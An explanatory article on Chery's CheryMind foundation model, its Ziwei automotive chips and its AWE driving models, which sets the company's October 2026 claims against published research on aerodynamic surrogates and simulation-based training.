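# Chery's CheryMind AI model and Ziwei automotive chips

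## What Chery announced in October 2026

Chery Automobile is a Chinese carmaker based in Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui. On 20 October 2026, at an annual conference there, it presented two technologies that many carmakers leave to suppliers. CheryMind is an AI model for the company's own work and for machines that act in the physical world. Ziwei is a family of automotive chips with three branches. The C series handles a car's central computing, the S series switches the electric power for its motor, and the M series controls vehicle functions. CheryMind already runs inside the company, while the C100, the chip meant to run such models in a car, is due in 2027.

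### The company

Chery (2026) reports that the group sold 2.207 million vehicles in the first nine months of 2026 and exported 1.551 million of them, about seven in ten. ifanr's *三十而立，奇瑞不想只做一家汽车公司* (2026), the most detailed account of the conference, adds that the company is nearly 30 years old and has led Chinese passenger-car brands in exports for 23 consecutive years. Autohaus' *Chery-Konzernstrategie* ranks Chery ninth among the world's carmakers and says its chairman, Yin Tongyue, wants the company to have its own AI models and chips to avoid becoming a contract manufacturer.

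Chery's shares have traded on the main board of the Hong Kong stock exchange since 25 September 2025, as the company announced at the previous year's conference (Chery, 2025). The prospectus, Chery's *全球發售* (2025), offered about 297 million shares at no more than HK$30.75 each, or at most HK$9.1 billion before any over-allotment. The listing requires Chery to publish accounts, which allow a rough check on its statements about its research.

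Chery says it spent over 110 billion yuan on research and development (R&D) in five years and has 313 laboratories. Yicai Global's *China's Chery Auto to Become AI-Driven Smart Tech Firm by 2035* (2026), citing the company's financial report, puts R&D spending at 6.7 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up 28 per cent. Five years at that pace would come to only 67 billion yuan, and the rise implies that earlier spending was lower still, so the two figures are unlikely to cover the same spending. The larger figure may include the wider Chery group, or spending that the accounts list under another heading, but that is a guess. It is close to the amount in the company's previous long-term plan, which Great Zhangwei's *Chery's "Yao Guang 2025" strategy* described as a bet of 100 billion yuan over five years.

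### The conference and Yaoguang 2035

The event began as a yearly technology day. Yin (2024) said in *在2024奇瑞全球创新大会上的主题发言* that Chery had expanded it that year into a week-long Global Innovation Conference, covering design, manufacturing and culture as well as engineering. The 2026 conference had the theme "Change" and drew more than 3,000 people, including local officials, suppliers and university representatives, according to 凤凰网's *奇瑞展望瑶光2035战略* (2026), which carries Chery's Chinese press text.

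Yin told them that Chery is a high-tech innovation company "in a carmaker's vest". According to Yicai Global, he also said he is happy when people say that Chery's cars are less and less like cars and Chery is less and less like a carmaker. Under a strategy called Yaoguang 2035, Chery aims to become a global technology company driven by AI within about ten years. (Yaoguang is the star at the tip of the Big Dipper's handle; Ziwei is an old Chinese name for the region of sky around the Pole Star.) *奇瑞发布垂类基础大模型CheryMind和紫微芯片* (Yu, 2026) lists the five features that Yin wants this company to have: electrification over the whole life cycle, coordinated intelligent systems, stronger global brands, deeper roots in foreign markets and an open ecosystem.

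These aspirations are hard to test, but the technical half of the strategy is more concrete. *Chery enters Yaoguang 2035 strategy phase, unveils AI model, chip portfolio* (Monika, 2026) describes it as one technology platform with four fields of application, which Chery calls "freedoms": mobility, energy, food production and daily life. Gao Xinhua, executive vice president and chief technology officer, presented the platform, first CheryMind and then the Ziwei chips. Four colleagues then presented the freedoms.

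For mobility, Chery showed the All-dimensional World Engine (AWE), its set of three models for assisted and automated driving, along with a robotaxi and a small electric aircraft. The energy part included a fast-charging system, developed with the battery maker CATL, that adds 500 kilometres of range in five minutes, and a system that lets parked cars feed electricity back into the grid. For food, Chery showed electric farm machines, and for daily life, robots that direct traffic, guide hospital patients or keep children company.

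Chery's English release, *Transcending Mobility* (2026), describes all of these as interconnected applications built on CheryMind. The claim is hard to take literally. One example is a solar and battery installation at a truck depot in Spain, which has already replaced diesel generators, and Chery does not explain what an AI model for physical machines contributes to it. Agreement between news outlets does not confirm such claims, because the outlets had the same material from Chery. Yu's report repeats whole sentences of the press text, and so does Lin's *奇瑞定下瑶光2035战略* (2026), which appeared a week after the event.

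### The model and the chips in outline

Chery calls CheryMind a vertical foundation model for physical AI. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and a vertical one is limited to a single industry. Physical AI perceives and acts in the physical world through cars, robots or other machines. CheryMind is therefore not mainly meant for chatting or writing, as ifanr points out, although much of its current work is in offices and factories.

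A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the data. The number of parameters largely determines how much memory the model needs. At one byte each, 100 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes. Inference means running the trained model on new input, such as camera images from the last fraction of a second. Training can take weeks in a data centre. The need to run urgent inference on board links Chery's model to its chips, because a moving car cannot wait for an answer over a mobile connection that may drop.

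Chery designed the C100 for a world model (a model that predicts how a scene will develop) with 100 billion parameters. The chip's neural processing unit (NPU), which is built for neural network arithmetic, would do most of the work. Chery gives the NPU speed as 2,400 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) for a pair of chips. TOPS is a peak rate that real programs seldom reach. Two TOPS figures are comparable only if they refer to the same number format, because a chip can often do about twice as many operations per second when each number takes up half as many bits.

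Chery also describes the C100 as automotive grade, a term that refers to stress tests for the heat, cold and long service life that a chip faces in a car but not in a phone. The Guangzhou municipal government's *名词解释*, an official glossary of chip terms, names AEC-Q100 as the important test standard for integrated circuits and AEC-Q101 as the one for discrete semiconductors, such as single power switches. Engineers run these tests on manufactured chips, so for a product due in 2027, "automotive grade" is a design goal until samples have passed.

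Chery states that the S1500, the power chip in the S series, meets ASIL-D, according to *Представлены процессоры и микросхемы Chery. Массовое производство уже началось* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. ASIL-D is the strictest safety class in ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Engineers determine the class based on how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could keep control. They first assign the class to a function of the car, for example that the motor must not accelerate without a command, and the parts that carry out that function must then meet the requirements of the class.

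The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineers' association, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the system only assists, and the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over within its permitted area and conditions, and a Level 5 car would need no one anywhere. Chery presents its robotaxi as Level 4. The "L2++" it promises for its ordinary models in China is an industry label for advanced Level 2 systems, not an SAE level, and the driver remains responsible.

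### From CheryGPT to CheryMind

CheryMind is the latest of several AI announcements Chery has made under different names. At the October 2024 conference Chery showed CheryGPT, an in-car voice assistant. Inside China Auto reported that it carries out tasks from ordinary speech and can speak up to 20 languages. In March 2025 the company issued a strategy for intelligent cars, and that October it added a large model for driving to its list of new technologies.

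At an "AI Night" on 17 January 2026, Chery disclosed that it had set up a Chip Research Institute to work on high-performance computing chips, according to Gasgoo's *Yin Tongyue* (2026). Gasgoo gives no founding date for the institute. It names Huawei, Nvidia and others as partners in fields that include chip development, so Chery may not be developing its "in-house" chips alone. Chery also claimed more than 20 years of AI research and over 40 billion yuan of spending on it. It dates that research from a small car of 2003 that had voice interaction, which shows how broadly it uses the word AI.

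In January, Chery spoke of a "2.0" era of intelligence. By the spring it had an "AI 2.0" strategy and a model named Carmind, which soon reached customers. *Chery оснастила Exeed Exlantix ES 2027 года 26 датчиками, чипами Nvidia* (2026) reported in July that the 2027 Exlantix ES, a saloon from Chery's premium brand Exeed, uses Carmind for the cabin's voice assistant. Carmind runs on a Qualcomm chip in that car.

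It is unclear whether CheryMind is Carmind under a new name. Chery's launch texts do not mention Carmind. On the eve of the conference, IT之家 (2026) announced the coming model as the first of its kind for the car industry. A renamed product would probably not be introduced that way, though companies use "first" loosely. The tasks also differ, since Carmind answers passengers while CheryMind is supposed to serve the whole company and all its machines.

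Other details suggest continuity with Chery's earlier AI work. ifanr reports that Chery can derive specialised models from CheryMind, including one for the smart cockpit, which is what Carmind is for. It also reports that CheryMind was connected to more than 400 company systems by launch. Building that many connections takes longer than a few weeks, and in January Chery was already describing AI tools in its research, production, supply chain, sales and service. CheryMind is most likely a new, wider framework for work that was already under way, and Carmind may be part of it, though Chery would have to confirm this.

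### What is in use and what is planned

At the conference, Chery presented both working systems and products that are still some way off. The table sorts the main parts of the model and chip announcement by the stage each had reached.

| Item | What it is | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CheryMind | Foundation model for Chery's business and for physical AI | In use inside the company |
| Eight-inch silicon carbide wafers | Material from which power chips are cut | In mass production |
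| Ziwei S1500 | Silicon carbide power chip in the 1,500-volt class | Specifications published, no production date found |
| Ziwei C100 | Central computing chip | Planned for 2027 |
| Ziwei M series | Vehicle-control chips | Presented, no specifications found |
| Five chip-packaging families | Housings and connections for chips across Chery's vehicles | Displayed, no details found |

The first row is based on ifanr's description of how employees use CheryMind. That description comes from Chery and doesn't cover cars on the road, but it is specific about systems and processes. The 2027 date for the C100 also comes from ifanr, which uses the verb 推出 ("bring out"). This could mean anything from producing a first sample to selling cars with the chip.

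TechNode's *Chery unveils automotive chip lineup spanning AI computing, silicon carbide* (2026) describes only the eight-inch silicon carbide wafers as being in mass production, and adds that they reduce costs by more than 30 per cent. A wafer is a round slice of semiconductor on which a factory makes many chips at once before cutting them apart. Producing the wafers in volume is a real step for the S series, but it does not establish that the S1500 itself is in production, and it has no bearing on the C100, which is a different kind of chip.

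The headline of the iXBT report translates as "Chery's processors and microchips presented. Mass production has already begun", which a reader would take to mean the whole Ziwei line. According to the report's text, only the wafers have reached mass production. The text also refers to silicon where TechNode refers to silicon carbide, probably by mistake, since the S series uses silicon carbide. iXBT adds that Chery released no details of the M series.

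## CheryMind, the AI model

Chery employees use CheryMind to help design, check and build cars. Chery also intends it as the common starting point for the models in its cars, aircraft and robots. The company has published figures for the internal work, including one aerodynamics result that can be compared with published research, but very little about the model itself.

### How a company builds a model for one industry

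Few companies train a large model from scratch, because training on general text and images is expensive and several developers release the parameters of finished models for free. A carmaker can adapt one of these open-weight models, license a closed one from a supplier or train its own. Training its own gives it full control over the design and the training data, but it has to pay to teach the model skills such as grammar, arithmetic and programming, which the free models already have.

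The company then continues the training on its own material. The model predicts the next piece of a document or recording, and the training program compares the prediction with what follows and adjusts the parameters slightly. After many repetitions, the model can handle the company's part names, abbreviations and drawing conventions. Too much training on company material erodes general skills, so developers usually mix in general material. A shorter round of fine-tuning follows, using example tasks paired with good answers.

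Developers use retrieval for facts that change, such as the latest revision of a drawing, because a model's parameters are poorly suited to storing them. A program splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When an employee asks a question, the program finds the closest passages and gives the model those passages along with the question. This lets the company correct a document without retraining the model.

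Tool calls connect the model to other software. The model produces a structured request instead of an answer, such as a request for last week's defect counts at one welding station. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Developers call a model that works through a task this way an agent.

Products need smaller models because a car has far less computing power than a data centre. Developers can train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. They can also fine-tune a copy for a single task, or store each parameter in fewer bits.

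Chery has described the later steps in developing CheryMind better than the earlier ones. It lists the data behind the model and says that the model connects to company systems, which implies retrieval, tool calls or both. ifanr names assisted driving, flight control, robots and farm machinery as fields for specialised models besides the cockpit, but does not explain how Chery derives these models. The only information on the starting point is a line in IT之家's preview of the conference, *奇瑞将于 10 月 20 日举办全球创新大会* (2026), which says that the model combines Chery's computing power, algorithms and data. That description fits both a model trained from scratch and an adapted one.

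The Chery NextAI Research Institute, which calls itself the group's hub for AI research, describes much the same sequence on its Hugging Face page. Industrial data and knowledge go into foundation models, and agents and applications build on those. Its research topics include language models for the car industry, models that interpret engineering drawings, and agents that use tools. These are aims, and Chery's releases on the conference do not link CheryMind to the institute. Gasgoo reports that an "AI Research Institute" was founded at Chery in 2024, and this may be the same body.

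### What the data can teach

Chery says that CheryMind draws on 700 terabytes of company knowledge, 200 petabytes (200,000 terabytes) of engineering data, 25 million driving clips and 5 million motion-capture clips for robots.

Company knowledge probably means reports, specifications, procedures and records of past faults. From these, a model can learn how Chery names things and how its engineers have solved earlier problems. 闫 (2026) mentions on the order of ten million research documents in *奇瑞2026全球创新大会*. If ten million documents filled the 700 TB, each would average 70 megabytes, enough for dozens of long novels in plain text. Most of the space must therefore go to material such as scans, drawings and slides, which a text model cannot use until other software has extracted their content.

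Chery does not give a breakdown of the engineering data. In a car company, the largest files usually come from simulations, test benches and vehicle recordings. A model can learn from them how a design behaves, such as how a change in a body panel alters the airflow or how a thinner bracket bends under load. This knowledge is rarely written down, so it is the part of Chery's collection that a general model is least likely to have been trained on. Learning it also requires networks built for shapes and physical quantities, such as grids of pressures, rather than text.

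A driving clip records what the car's sensors picked up and what the driver did. A model trained on such clips can learn how traffic scenes develop and what a good driver would do. Chery calls its clips "coach-level", which presumably means it selected them for good driving, because a model trained to imitate average drivers would also copy their bad habits. Chery does not give the length of a clip, but at 20 seconds each, 25 million clips would total about 139,000 hours.

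Motion capture tracks the position of a person's joints many times a second, with cameras or with sensors on the body. Developers can use it to teach a robot how the limbs and trunk work together when someone walks, turns or lifts a box. They first have to convert the movements, because a robot has different proportions and weights from a person and is driven by motors. The recordings also contain little information about force, since a hand that holds a cup lightly follows almost the same path as one that squeezes it.

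It is unclear whether these four quantities are separate. ifanr lists them side by side, but the wording in 闫's article includes the clips in the 700 TB and 200 PB. That article carries a disclaimer that it may be company publicity, so it is no more independent than the others.

Storage space is a poor measure of training data. A company archive holds backups, superseded versions and near-identical recordings of the same commute. Developers remove duplicates, faulty files and material they cannot use for legal or privacy reasons, and reserve some of the rest for testing. They also compress the remaining data. Video from eight cameras at 20 megabits per second each takes up 400 megabytes in 20 seconds. At that rate, the 25 million driving clips would fill 10 PB, a twentieth of the engineering archive. Uncompressed recordings of the same scenes would need far more space.

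The gap is even clearer in simulation. *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning* (Keum and Warey, 2026) describes how General Motors trained a network to predict aerodynamic forces. The main training set had 411 simulated cases, each on a mesh of about 6 million points. The coordinates, pressure and friction at each point are seven numbers, so at four bytes per number the set would take up roughly 70 gigabytes, less than a millionth of 200 PB. For such a task, the number of different car shapes matters much more than the number of bytes.

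Training on a large dataset also takes computing power. The National's *Future travel starts now* (2026), an advertising feature for Chery's Jetour brand, lists a "Sky Dome" supercomputing centre and a "Star Sea" big data platform among the conference exhibits, but gives no capacity for either.

### Use inside the company

CheryMind connects to more than 400 company systems and 1,500 end-to-end business processes. A system here is a piece of software, such as a parts database, while a process is a series of tasks that may involve several systems, such as those leading from a customer's complaint to a changed part. The model also covers more than 200 business scenarios, presumably the kinds of task employees use it for, in areas such as computer-aided design (CAD), quality management and production.

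A quality engineer might ask CheryMind about a door rattle that customers have reported. The model could retrieve earlier reports of similar noises, look up the affected cars' build dates in the production system, and find that all the cars have hinges from one batch. The engineer would still have to take a door apart to check. Chery has not published a worked example of this kind, so it is unclear how much CheryMind does by itself. Its connections to other systems may let it only read data, or also change records or start orders.

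The outlets disagree about how many people use CheryMind. IT之家's *奇瑞CheryMind垂域基础大模型亮相，为物理AI而生* (2026), a short report from the conference hall, says that more than 60,000 employees use it every day. ifanr also gives the figure 60,000, but in 人次, a Chinese unit that counts each use rather than each person. ifanr's figure could therefore come from 6,000 people who each open the tool ten times in a day.

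TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports that Chery has more than 30,000 research and engineering staff. Sixty thousand daily users would be about twice that number, so factory and office staff would also have to use the tool routinely. That is possible if Chery has built the model into software that employees already use. Sixty thousand daily uses would be modest for a company of this size, averaging 40 for each of the 1,500 processes. Both outlets relay the same presentation, so Chery would have to clarify whether it meant users or uses.

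None of these figures measures benefit. The closest figures to that are from January 2026, before CheryMind launched, and concern Chery's AI tools for programmers. According to Gasgoo, vice president Xie Baojun said the tools raise coding efficiency by 40 per cent and code quality by 45 per cent, and intercept 85 per cent of defects. These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline or a definition of quality.

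### Six design cycles in three days

TecnoAndroid reports from the conference that Chery completed six cycles of aerodynamic simulation and optimisation in three days, compared with about 125 days using its conventional method. Chery's English releases of 20 October and 4 November do not include these figures. In each cycle, engineers change the body's shape, calculate the airflow around it and use the result to decide on the next change. The average cycle falls from about three weeks to half a day, which is about 42 times faster.

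A 42-fold gain leaves only 2.4 per cent of the old time, and shortening one step would not achieve that. If the airflow calculation had taken half of each three-week cycle, making it instant would only have doubled the speed. Chery must also have shortened steps such as preparing the geometry, waiting for computer time or choosing the next shape. This fits TecnoAndroid's account, in which CheryMind generates and compares many design alternatives to help engineers find the most promising ones.

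The number is harder to interpret because Chery has not said which car it used, how many shapes it examined per cycle, how much it reduced drag, or how closely the quick results matched a full simulation. It is also unclear whether the three days include preparing any training data. The result covers only one design task, and developing a whole car also involves crash safety, production planning, road tests and much other work that a faster airflow calculation does not shorten.

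Drag matters most to electric cars at motorway speed because it grows with the square of the speed. Engineers describe the contribution of a car's shape with the drag coefficient. For a car with a frontal area of 2.3 square metres at 120 kilometres per hour, lowering the coefficient by 0.01 saves about 0.4 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres at the wheels. Engineers usually reach a good coefficient by adding up many such small gains, so it helps to be able to try more shapes before the design is final.

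Chery was using AI in aerodynamics well before CheryMind. It used AI-based simulation to refine the shape of a concept car with a body modelled on a tuna, and claimed a drag coefficient of 0.168, according to the German report *KI denkt, Thunfisch inspiriert*. The design went through more than 2,000 optimisation cases, according to *Кинезите го направија најаеродинамичниот автомобил на светот* on the Macedonian news site Denar (2023). Chery therefore probably had experience and past simulations to draw on.

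### How engineers simulate airflow

Conventional simulation, called computational fluid dynamics (CFD), starts from the car's CAD model. Engineers close gaps in the surface, remove details that do not matter to the flow and define a block of air around the body, like the inside of a wind tunnel. Software then divides this air into a mesh of small cells. The cells have to be smallest near the surface and in the wake, where the flow changes over short distances.

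The solver, the program that does the calculation, applies the Navier–Stokes equations to each cell. Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralCFD*, give them in the form that suits cars, which drive slowly enough for engineers to treat air as incompressible:

∂u/∂t = −u·∇u + μ∇²u − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the air, p its pressure, μ its viscosity and f any outside force. The first equation describes how the velocity at a point changes over time. Moving air carries its own motion along, viscosity evens out differences in speed, and air accelerates from high pressure towards low. The second equation requires as much air to leave a cell as enters it. Every cell affects its neighbours, so the solver goes through the mesh repeatedly until the values settle or it has simulated enough time for a reliable average.

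Air behind a car breaks up into turbulent eddies of all sizes, down to tiny ones whose motion turns into heat. Simulating a whole car with a mesh fine enough to capture them all would take too much computing power, so engineers approximate. RANS, the common approach that needs the least computing power, solves for the average flow and estimates the effect of the fluctuations. It is less reliable where the flow separates from the body, as it does at the rear of most cars. Large-eddy simulation calculates the big eddies and estimates only the small ones. Hybrid methods use RANS close to the surface and large-eddy simulation elsewhere.

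The public dataset DrivAerNet contains RANS simulations with 8 to 16 million cells each, while DrivAerML, also public, contains hybrid simulations with 160 million cells each. Bleeker and colleagues describe hybrid simulations as the most accurate kind that carmakers routinely use.

Finally, the software adds up the forces on the car's surface. On each small patch, pressure pushes at right angles to the surface and friction pulls along it. The backward part of the total force is the drag, F. The drag coefficient is C = 2F/(ρv²A), where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed and A the reference area of the car. The drag depends only on values at the surface, but the solver has to calculate the flow in the whole block of air to obtain them.

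### How a neural network predicts the result

A neural surrogate is a neural network that replaces the solver. Developers collect finished simulations that pair each car shape with the pressure and friction at points on its surface, and train the network to predict these values from the shape. The network can then calculate them for a new shape without solving the flow equations.

*NeuralCFD* describes one such design in detail. The network receives the car as a cloud of points. It selects a small random set of these points, called supernodes, and gathers information about the nearby surface at each one. An operation called attention then lets every supernode exchange information with every other, because distant parts of a car influence each other. For example, the front grille can alter the wake. Finally, the network uses the supernodes to predict the pressure at any point on the surface.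 Software adds up the predictions to get the drag, as it would after a simulation.

The network can predict only the car's surface and skip the air away from it. In DrivAerML, the surface has 8.8 million cells, compared with 160 million in the volume. The network also works from the raw geometry, so it doesn't need the simulation mesh that a conventional workflow has to rebuild for each changed shape. Both savings would help a carmaker that wants to finish a design cycle in half a day.

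Keum and Warey review alternatives to attention for linking the parts of a car. Networks made for images need a regular grid, which fits curved bodies poorly. Graph networks pass information from each mesh point to its neighbours, so information takes many steps to travel from the grille to the wake. DoMINO and other neural operators, which learn a mapping from a whole shape to a whole flow field, still have trouble with such long distances. In the comparisons Keum and Warey cite, networks with attention are the most accurate, but they need a lot of memory.

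The results are very good on shapes similar to the training data. Bleeker and colleagues predicted the whole surface of DrivAerML cars within seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU), with drag and lift coefficients that almost matched the simulations. When they first trained a network on simulations that need little computing power, they needed only half as many of the more demanding ones. In *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, Alkin, Kurle and colleagues (2025) tested a successor, AB-UPT, on sport utility vehicles and aircraft. It predicted the total forces almost perfectly within seconds, and training took less than a day on one GPU.

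Both groups work at Emmi AI, the Austrian company behind these networks, and both measured accuracy against simulations, not real cars. DrivAerML also consists of variants of one reference car. A network can do well on such a set because the shapes differ in fairly few ways. Bleeker and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 design parameters can describe a wide range of conventional cars.

Chery's method may differ. It could combine a surrogate with automated meshing, run a conventional solver on faster hardware, or use CheryMind mainly to choose which shapes to simulate. If it uses a surrogate, that network could be small. The General Motors version of AB-UPT has 61 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the 100 billion that Chery designed the C100 to handle. CheryMind might then call a small specialised network as a tool, and the result would be weak evidence about the big model.

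### Unfamiliar shapes and final checks

A carmaker's next model may differ from its earlier ones, so Keum and Warey tested this case with five families of vehicles. They trained AB-UPT on four families, adapted it to the fifth with only 20 simulations, and repeated the test with each family in turn as the unfamiliar one. They had first enlarged the network because the published version was not accurate enough for the complex bodies of production vehicles.

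They compared three ways of adapting the network and scored the predictions with R², where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Method | What changes during adaptation | R² on the unfamiliar family |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All 61 million parameters | 0.40 |
| Lightweight fine-tuning | Only the last layers | Below 0 |
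| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Small added corrections in every layer | 0.85 |

Full fine-tuning failed because 20 examples are too few to determine 61 million parameters, so the network fitted those examples too closely and did badly on others. Lightweight fine-tuning did not change the part of the network that interprets the shape, which had not been trained on such a body. LoRA also keeps the original parameters, but adds a correction to each layer, built from two narrow tables of numbers. For a layer with a million parameters, the correction may have only 16,000. This lets the network adjust to the new shapes without memorising the 20 examples.

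LoRA even did better than a network trained from scratch on three times as many simulations of the new family. Still, an R² of 0.85 means a typical error nearly two-fifths as large as the spread of the values. That is accurate enough to discard poor designs early, but not to choose between two bodies whose drag coefficients differ by a few thousandths, a choice engineers often face late in a project.

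Chery's comparison also depends on how much work went into producing the training data. Keum and Warey point out that covering many vehicle families over several design generations could take more simulations than the development work itself. A company that already has thousands of suitable results has an advantage. If Chery had to produce its training data specially, it saved less than 122 days, at least on the first car.

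An optimisation program looks for the shape with the lowest predicted drag, so it may choose one whose drag the network has underestimated. This becomes more likely as the program moves further from the training examples. Engineers can guard against it by running a full simulation of the best candidates and adding the results to the training data.

A full simulation is an approximation, so wind tunnel tests are still necessary. The turbulence model may wrongly predict where the air separates from the body, and a surrogate trained on such simulations inherits the error. A real car also has turning wheels, air passing through the radiator, and panel gaps that vary slightly from one car to the next. Simulations can include some of this, but only measurement shows whether the results are accurate. TecnoAndroid notes that CheryMind's designs still have to pass engineering validation, further simulations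 and physical tests. The surrogate shortens the search for a good shape, but the final checks take as long as before.

### What Chery has not published

Chery has not said how many parameters CheryMind has. The C100 is meant to run a model with 100 billion parameters, but CheryMind works in data centres and could be larger or smaller than any version for cars. CheryMind's architecture is also unknown. The name could refer to one network that handles text, drawings, video and movement, or to a family of separate networks. Chery's *From the Cockpit to the Physical World*, a release of 4 November 2026, states that the company's robotaxi, aircraft and robots "share this foundation", which could describe either arrangement.

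CheryMind's base model is perhaps the most important unknown. If Chery adapted another developer's model, its claim to have its own AI would rest on the data and the adaptation, and the base model's licence would matter. Gasgoo lists Alibaba and ByteDance, which both develop large models, among Chery's partners. Either could have supplied the base model, but there is no direct evidence that either did.

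Benchmark results are missing too. In the November release, Chery argues that engineering, large-scale deployment and real-world validation are better measures of physical AI than computing power, parameters or rankings alone. The argument has some merit, since a test of general knowledge does not show whether a robot can carry a tray. But the number of connected systems does not show this either. Chery could publish results that fit its own standard, such as the error in predicted drag for cars it later measured in a wind tunnel, or the share of production faults that CheryMind found before an inspector did.

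Outsiders had no model to test before the launch. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page of the Chery NextAI Research Institute listed no public models or datasets. Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub had only two public repositories, one for its profile and one for its website. On both pages, the institute invites universities and companies to collaborate on car-industry models, agents and evaluation. Chery's conference releases do not mention a download, a paid service or a technical report for CheryMind.

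## The driving models and the machines built on them

The All-dimensional World Engine (AWE), which Chery's English releases call the "CHERY All-World Engine", is meant for both customers' cars and robotaxis. It consists of three models: Goujing (构境) builds traffic scenes, Guanyu (观语) interprets signs, language and the route, and Xingce (行策) decides what the car does. Hu Weilong, a Chery vice president, told reporters on the day of the conference that AWE would go live by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网汽车's *奇瑞的“Change”答卷* (2026).

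### From a traffic scene to a driving decision

Hu called Goujing a driving school for global data. It generates many more scenes from recordings made in China and those that Chery may legally bring back from other countries. Guanyu builds on a language model, and its tasks include interpreting signs and scenes in places such as South Asia and Africa, where their meanings differ from those in China. Xingce turns the interpretation into a manoeuvre and, according to ifanr, is supposed to anticipate risks instead of only reacting to them.

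Goujing probably runs in a data centre, long before a customer's journey, while Guanyu and Xingce have to run in the car. Chery has not published how the three connect, so the inputs and outputs below are inferred from each model's task.

| Model | Input | Output | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goujing | Recorded drives, perhaps with a description of the scene wanted | Simulated traffic scenes | Scenes that look right but in which cars, people or tyres behave wrongly |
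| Guanyu | Camera images and the navigation route | The meaning of the scene, such as which lanes are open | A misread sign, or a correct reading applied to the wrong lane |
| Xingce | That meaning, plus the positions and speeds of other road users | A path and speed for the next few seconds | A badly timed manoeuvre, or so much caution that the car blocks traffic |

Suppose workers have closed the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in each direction. A temporary sign stands 300 metres before the cones, and the navigation route turns right just after them. Hu gave the similar examples of lanes that change direction at rush hour and temporary traffic control, where the car has to work out what to do at that moment instead of only obeying the lights.

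Goujing is used months earlier. From a few recordings of roadworks, it could generate the same site at dusk, in rain, with the sign knocked over or with the text in Thai. If the cones stand in a neat row in all these scenes, the other two models are not trained on a site where the wind has scattered them.

The route keeps right, but a sign directs traffic left. Guanyu has to reconcile these seemingly conflicting instructions by recognising that the right lane ends in 300 metres and that the car can still make the turn afterwards. A system that gave the route priority would stay in the closing lane and, at 60 kilometres per hour, reach the cones in 18 seconds.

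Xingce then looks for a gap in the left lane. A lane change takes perhaps five seconds, so the car can let a few others pass first. If a lorry hides the sign until the car is 80 metres from the cones, less than five seconds remain. Merging is then risky, but the car still has room to brake gently to a stop.

Xingce cannot correct Guanyu's mistakes. If Guanyu wrongly identifies the left lane as the closed one, the car will keep heading for the cones even if Xingce executes the manoeuvre perfectly. Developers therefore usually add a separate check that brakes for any solid object, regardless of the sign.

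### Learning to drive in a simulator

The driving policy is the part of the software that chooses actions. Developers can train it to copy what human drivers did in recorded clips, but a recording cannot show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. If the policy steers half a metre further left than the driver did, the other cars in the clip carry on as before. A world model predicts the next scene from the current scene and the policy's action, so a neighbouring car can brake or swerve in response.

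This makes reinforcement learning possible. The policy tries actions in simulation, a program scores the results, for example with points for progress and a large penalty for a collision, and training adjusts the policy to raise its average total:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],  with sₜ₊₁ drawn from p̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the policy, sₜ is the scene at step t, aₜ is the action the policy chooses, and rₜ is the score for that step. p̂ is the world model's prediction of what happens next. Real traffic follows a different distribution, p, which nobody can write down. Training improves the policy only against p̂, so the policy can learn driving habits from systematic differences between p̂ and p.

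If rain reduces a car's braking from 8 to 5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 60 kilometres per hour rises from about 17 metres to 28. A policy trained in a simulator that left grip unchanged in the rain would start braking about 10 metres too late. Similarly, if the simulated drivers always give way, the policy learns to cut in front of them. As in the search for a low-drag body, optimisation makes such errors worse, because some high scores are possible only by exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

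Errors also build up, because each predicted scene is the starting point for the next. If every step has a 1 per cent chance of departing from what could really happen, and the model predicts ten steps per second, about 60 per cent of five-second simulations stay realistic to the end. Developers can measure this by replaying the actions from a recorded drive in the simulator and checking how soon the simulation diverges from the recording.

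Chery is following an established approach. 智驾网's *物理AI爆火，智驾技术迎来终局？* (2026) observed in July that the leading Chinese developers were converging on simulated worlds and reinforcement learning. The robotaxi company WeRide pairs two models in a similar way, according to its *From Physical AI to Scaled Deployment* (2026). One extracts physical facts from road recordings, and the other uses those facts to generate scenes for training in rare situations. WeRide says this improves development efficiency, but its announcement does not compare collision rates with and without the generated scenes. Chery has not published such a comparison for AWE either.

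### What 700,000 scenes can cover

The main argument for generated scenes is that they can reproduce rare events. Hu said Chery tests a new system for several months with dozens of cars in more than 40 cities before it reaches customers. Fifty cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day for four months would cover 1.8 million kilometres. They would have about a one in six chance of encountering a hazard that occurs once every 10 million kilometres. A simulator can produce that hazard a thousand times in an afternoon, provided someone has thought of it or a recording contains something like it.

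Chery says Goujing has built more than 700,000 scenes, including 300,000 high-risk and 20,000 extreme ones. More than two-fifths of the library is dangerous, a far higher share than on any real road. Training on so many dangerous scenes is useful practice, but it can make the policy too cautious. If a pedestrian steps out in one of every ten training scenes but only one of every 100,000 real ones, the policy may brake for people merely standing at the kerb. Developers correct for this by mixing in ordinary driving or giving the dangerous scenes less weight.

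The total also depends on how Chery counts scenes. It could reach 700,000 with 700 situations in a thousand variations each, or with 700,000 unrelated situations, but a model would learn far more from the unrelated ones. How well the scenes work as a test depends on whether Chery keeps whole situations out of the training set, because a junction in rain is an easy test for a policy that has trained at the same junction in sunshine.

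If a policy passed 20,000 independent test scenes without a failure, we could be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate in such scenes is below about 3 in 20,000. This limit applies to simulation, and the real-world rate could be higher. Over the 300,000 high-risk scenes, a pass rate of 99.9 per cent would mean 300 failures.

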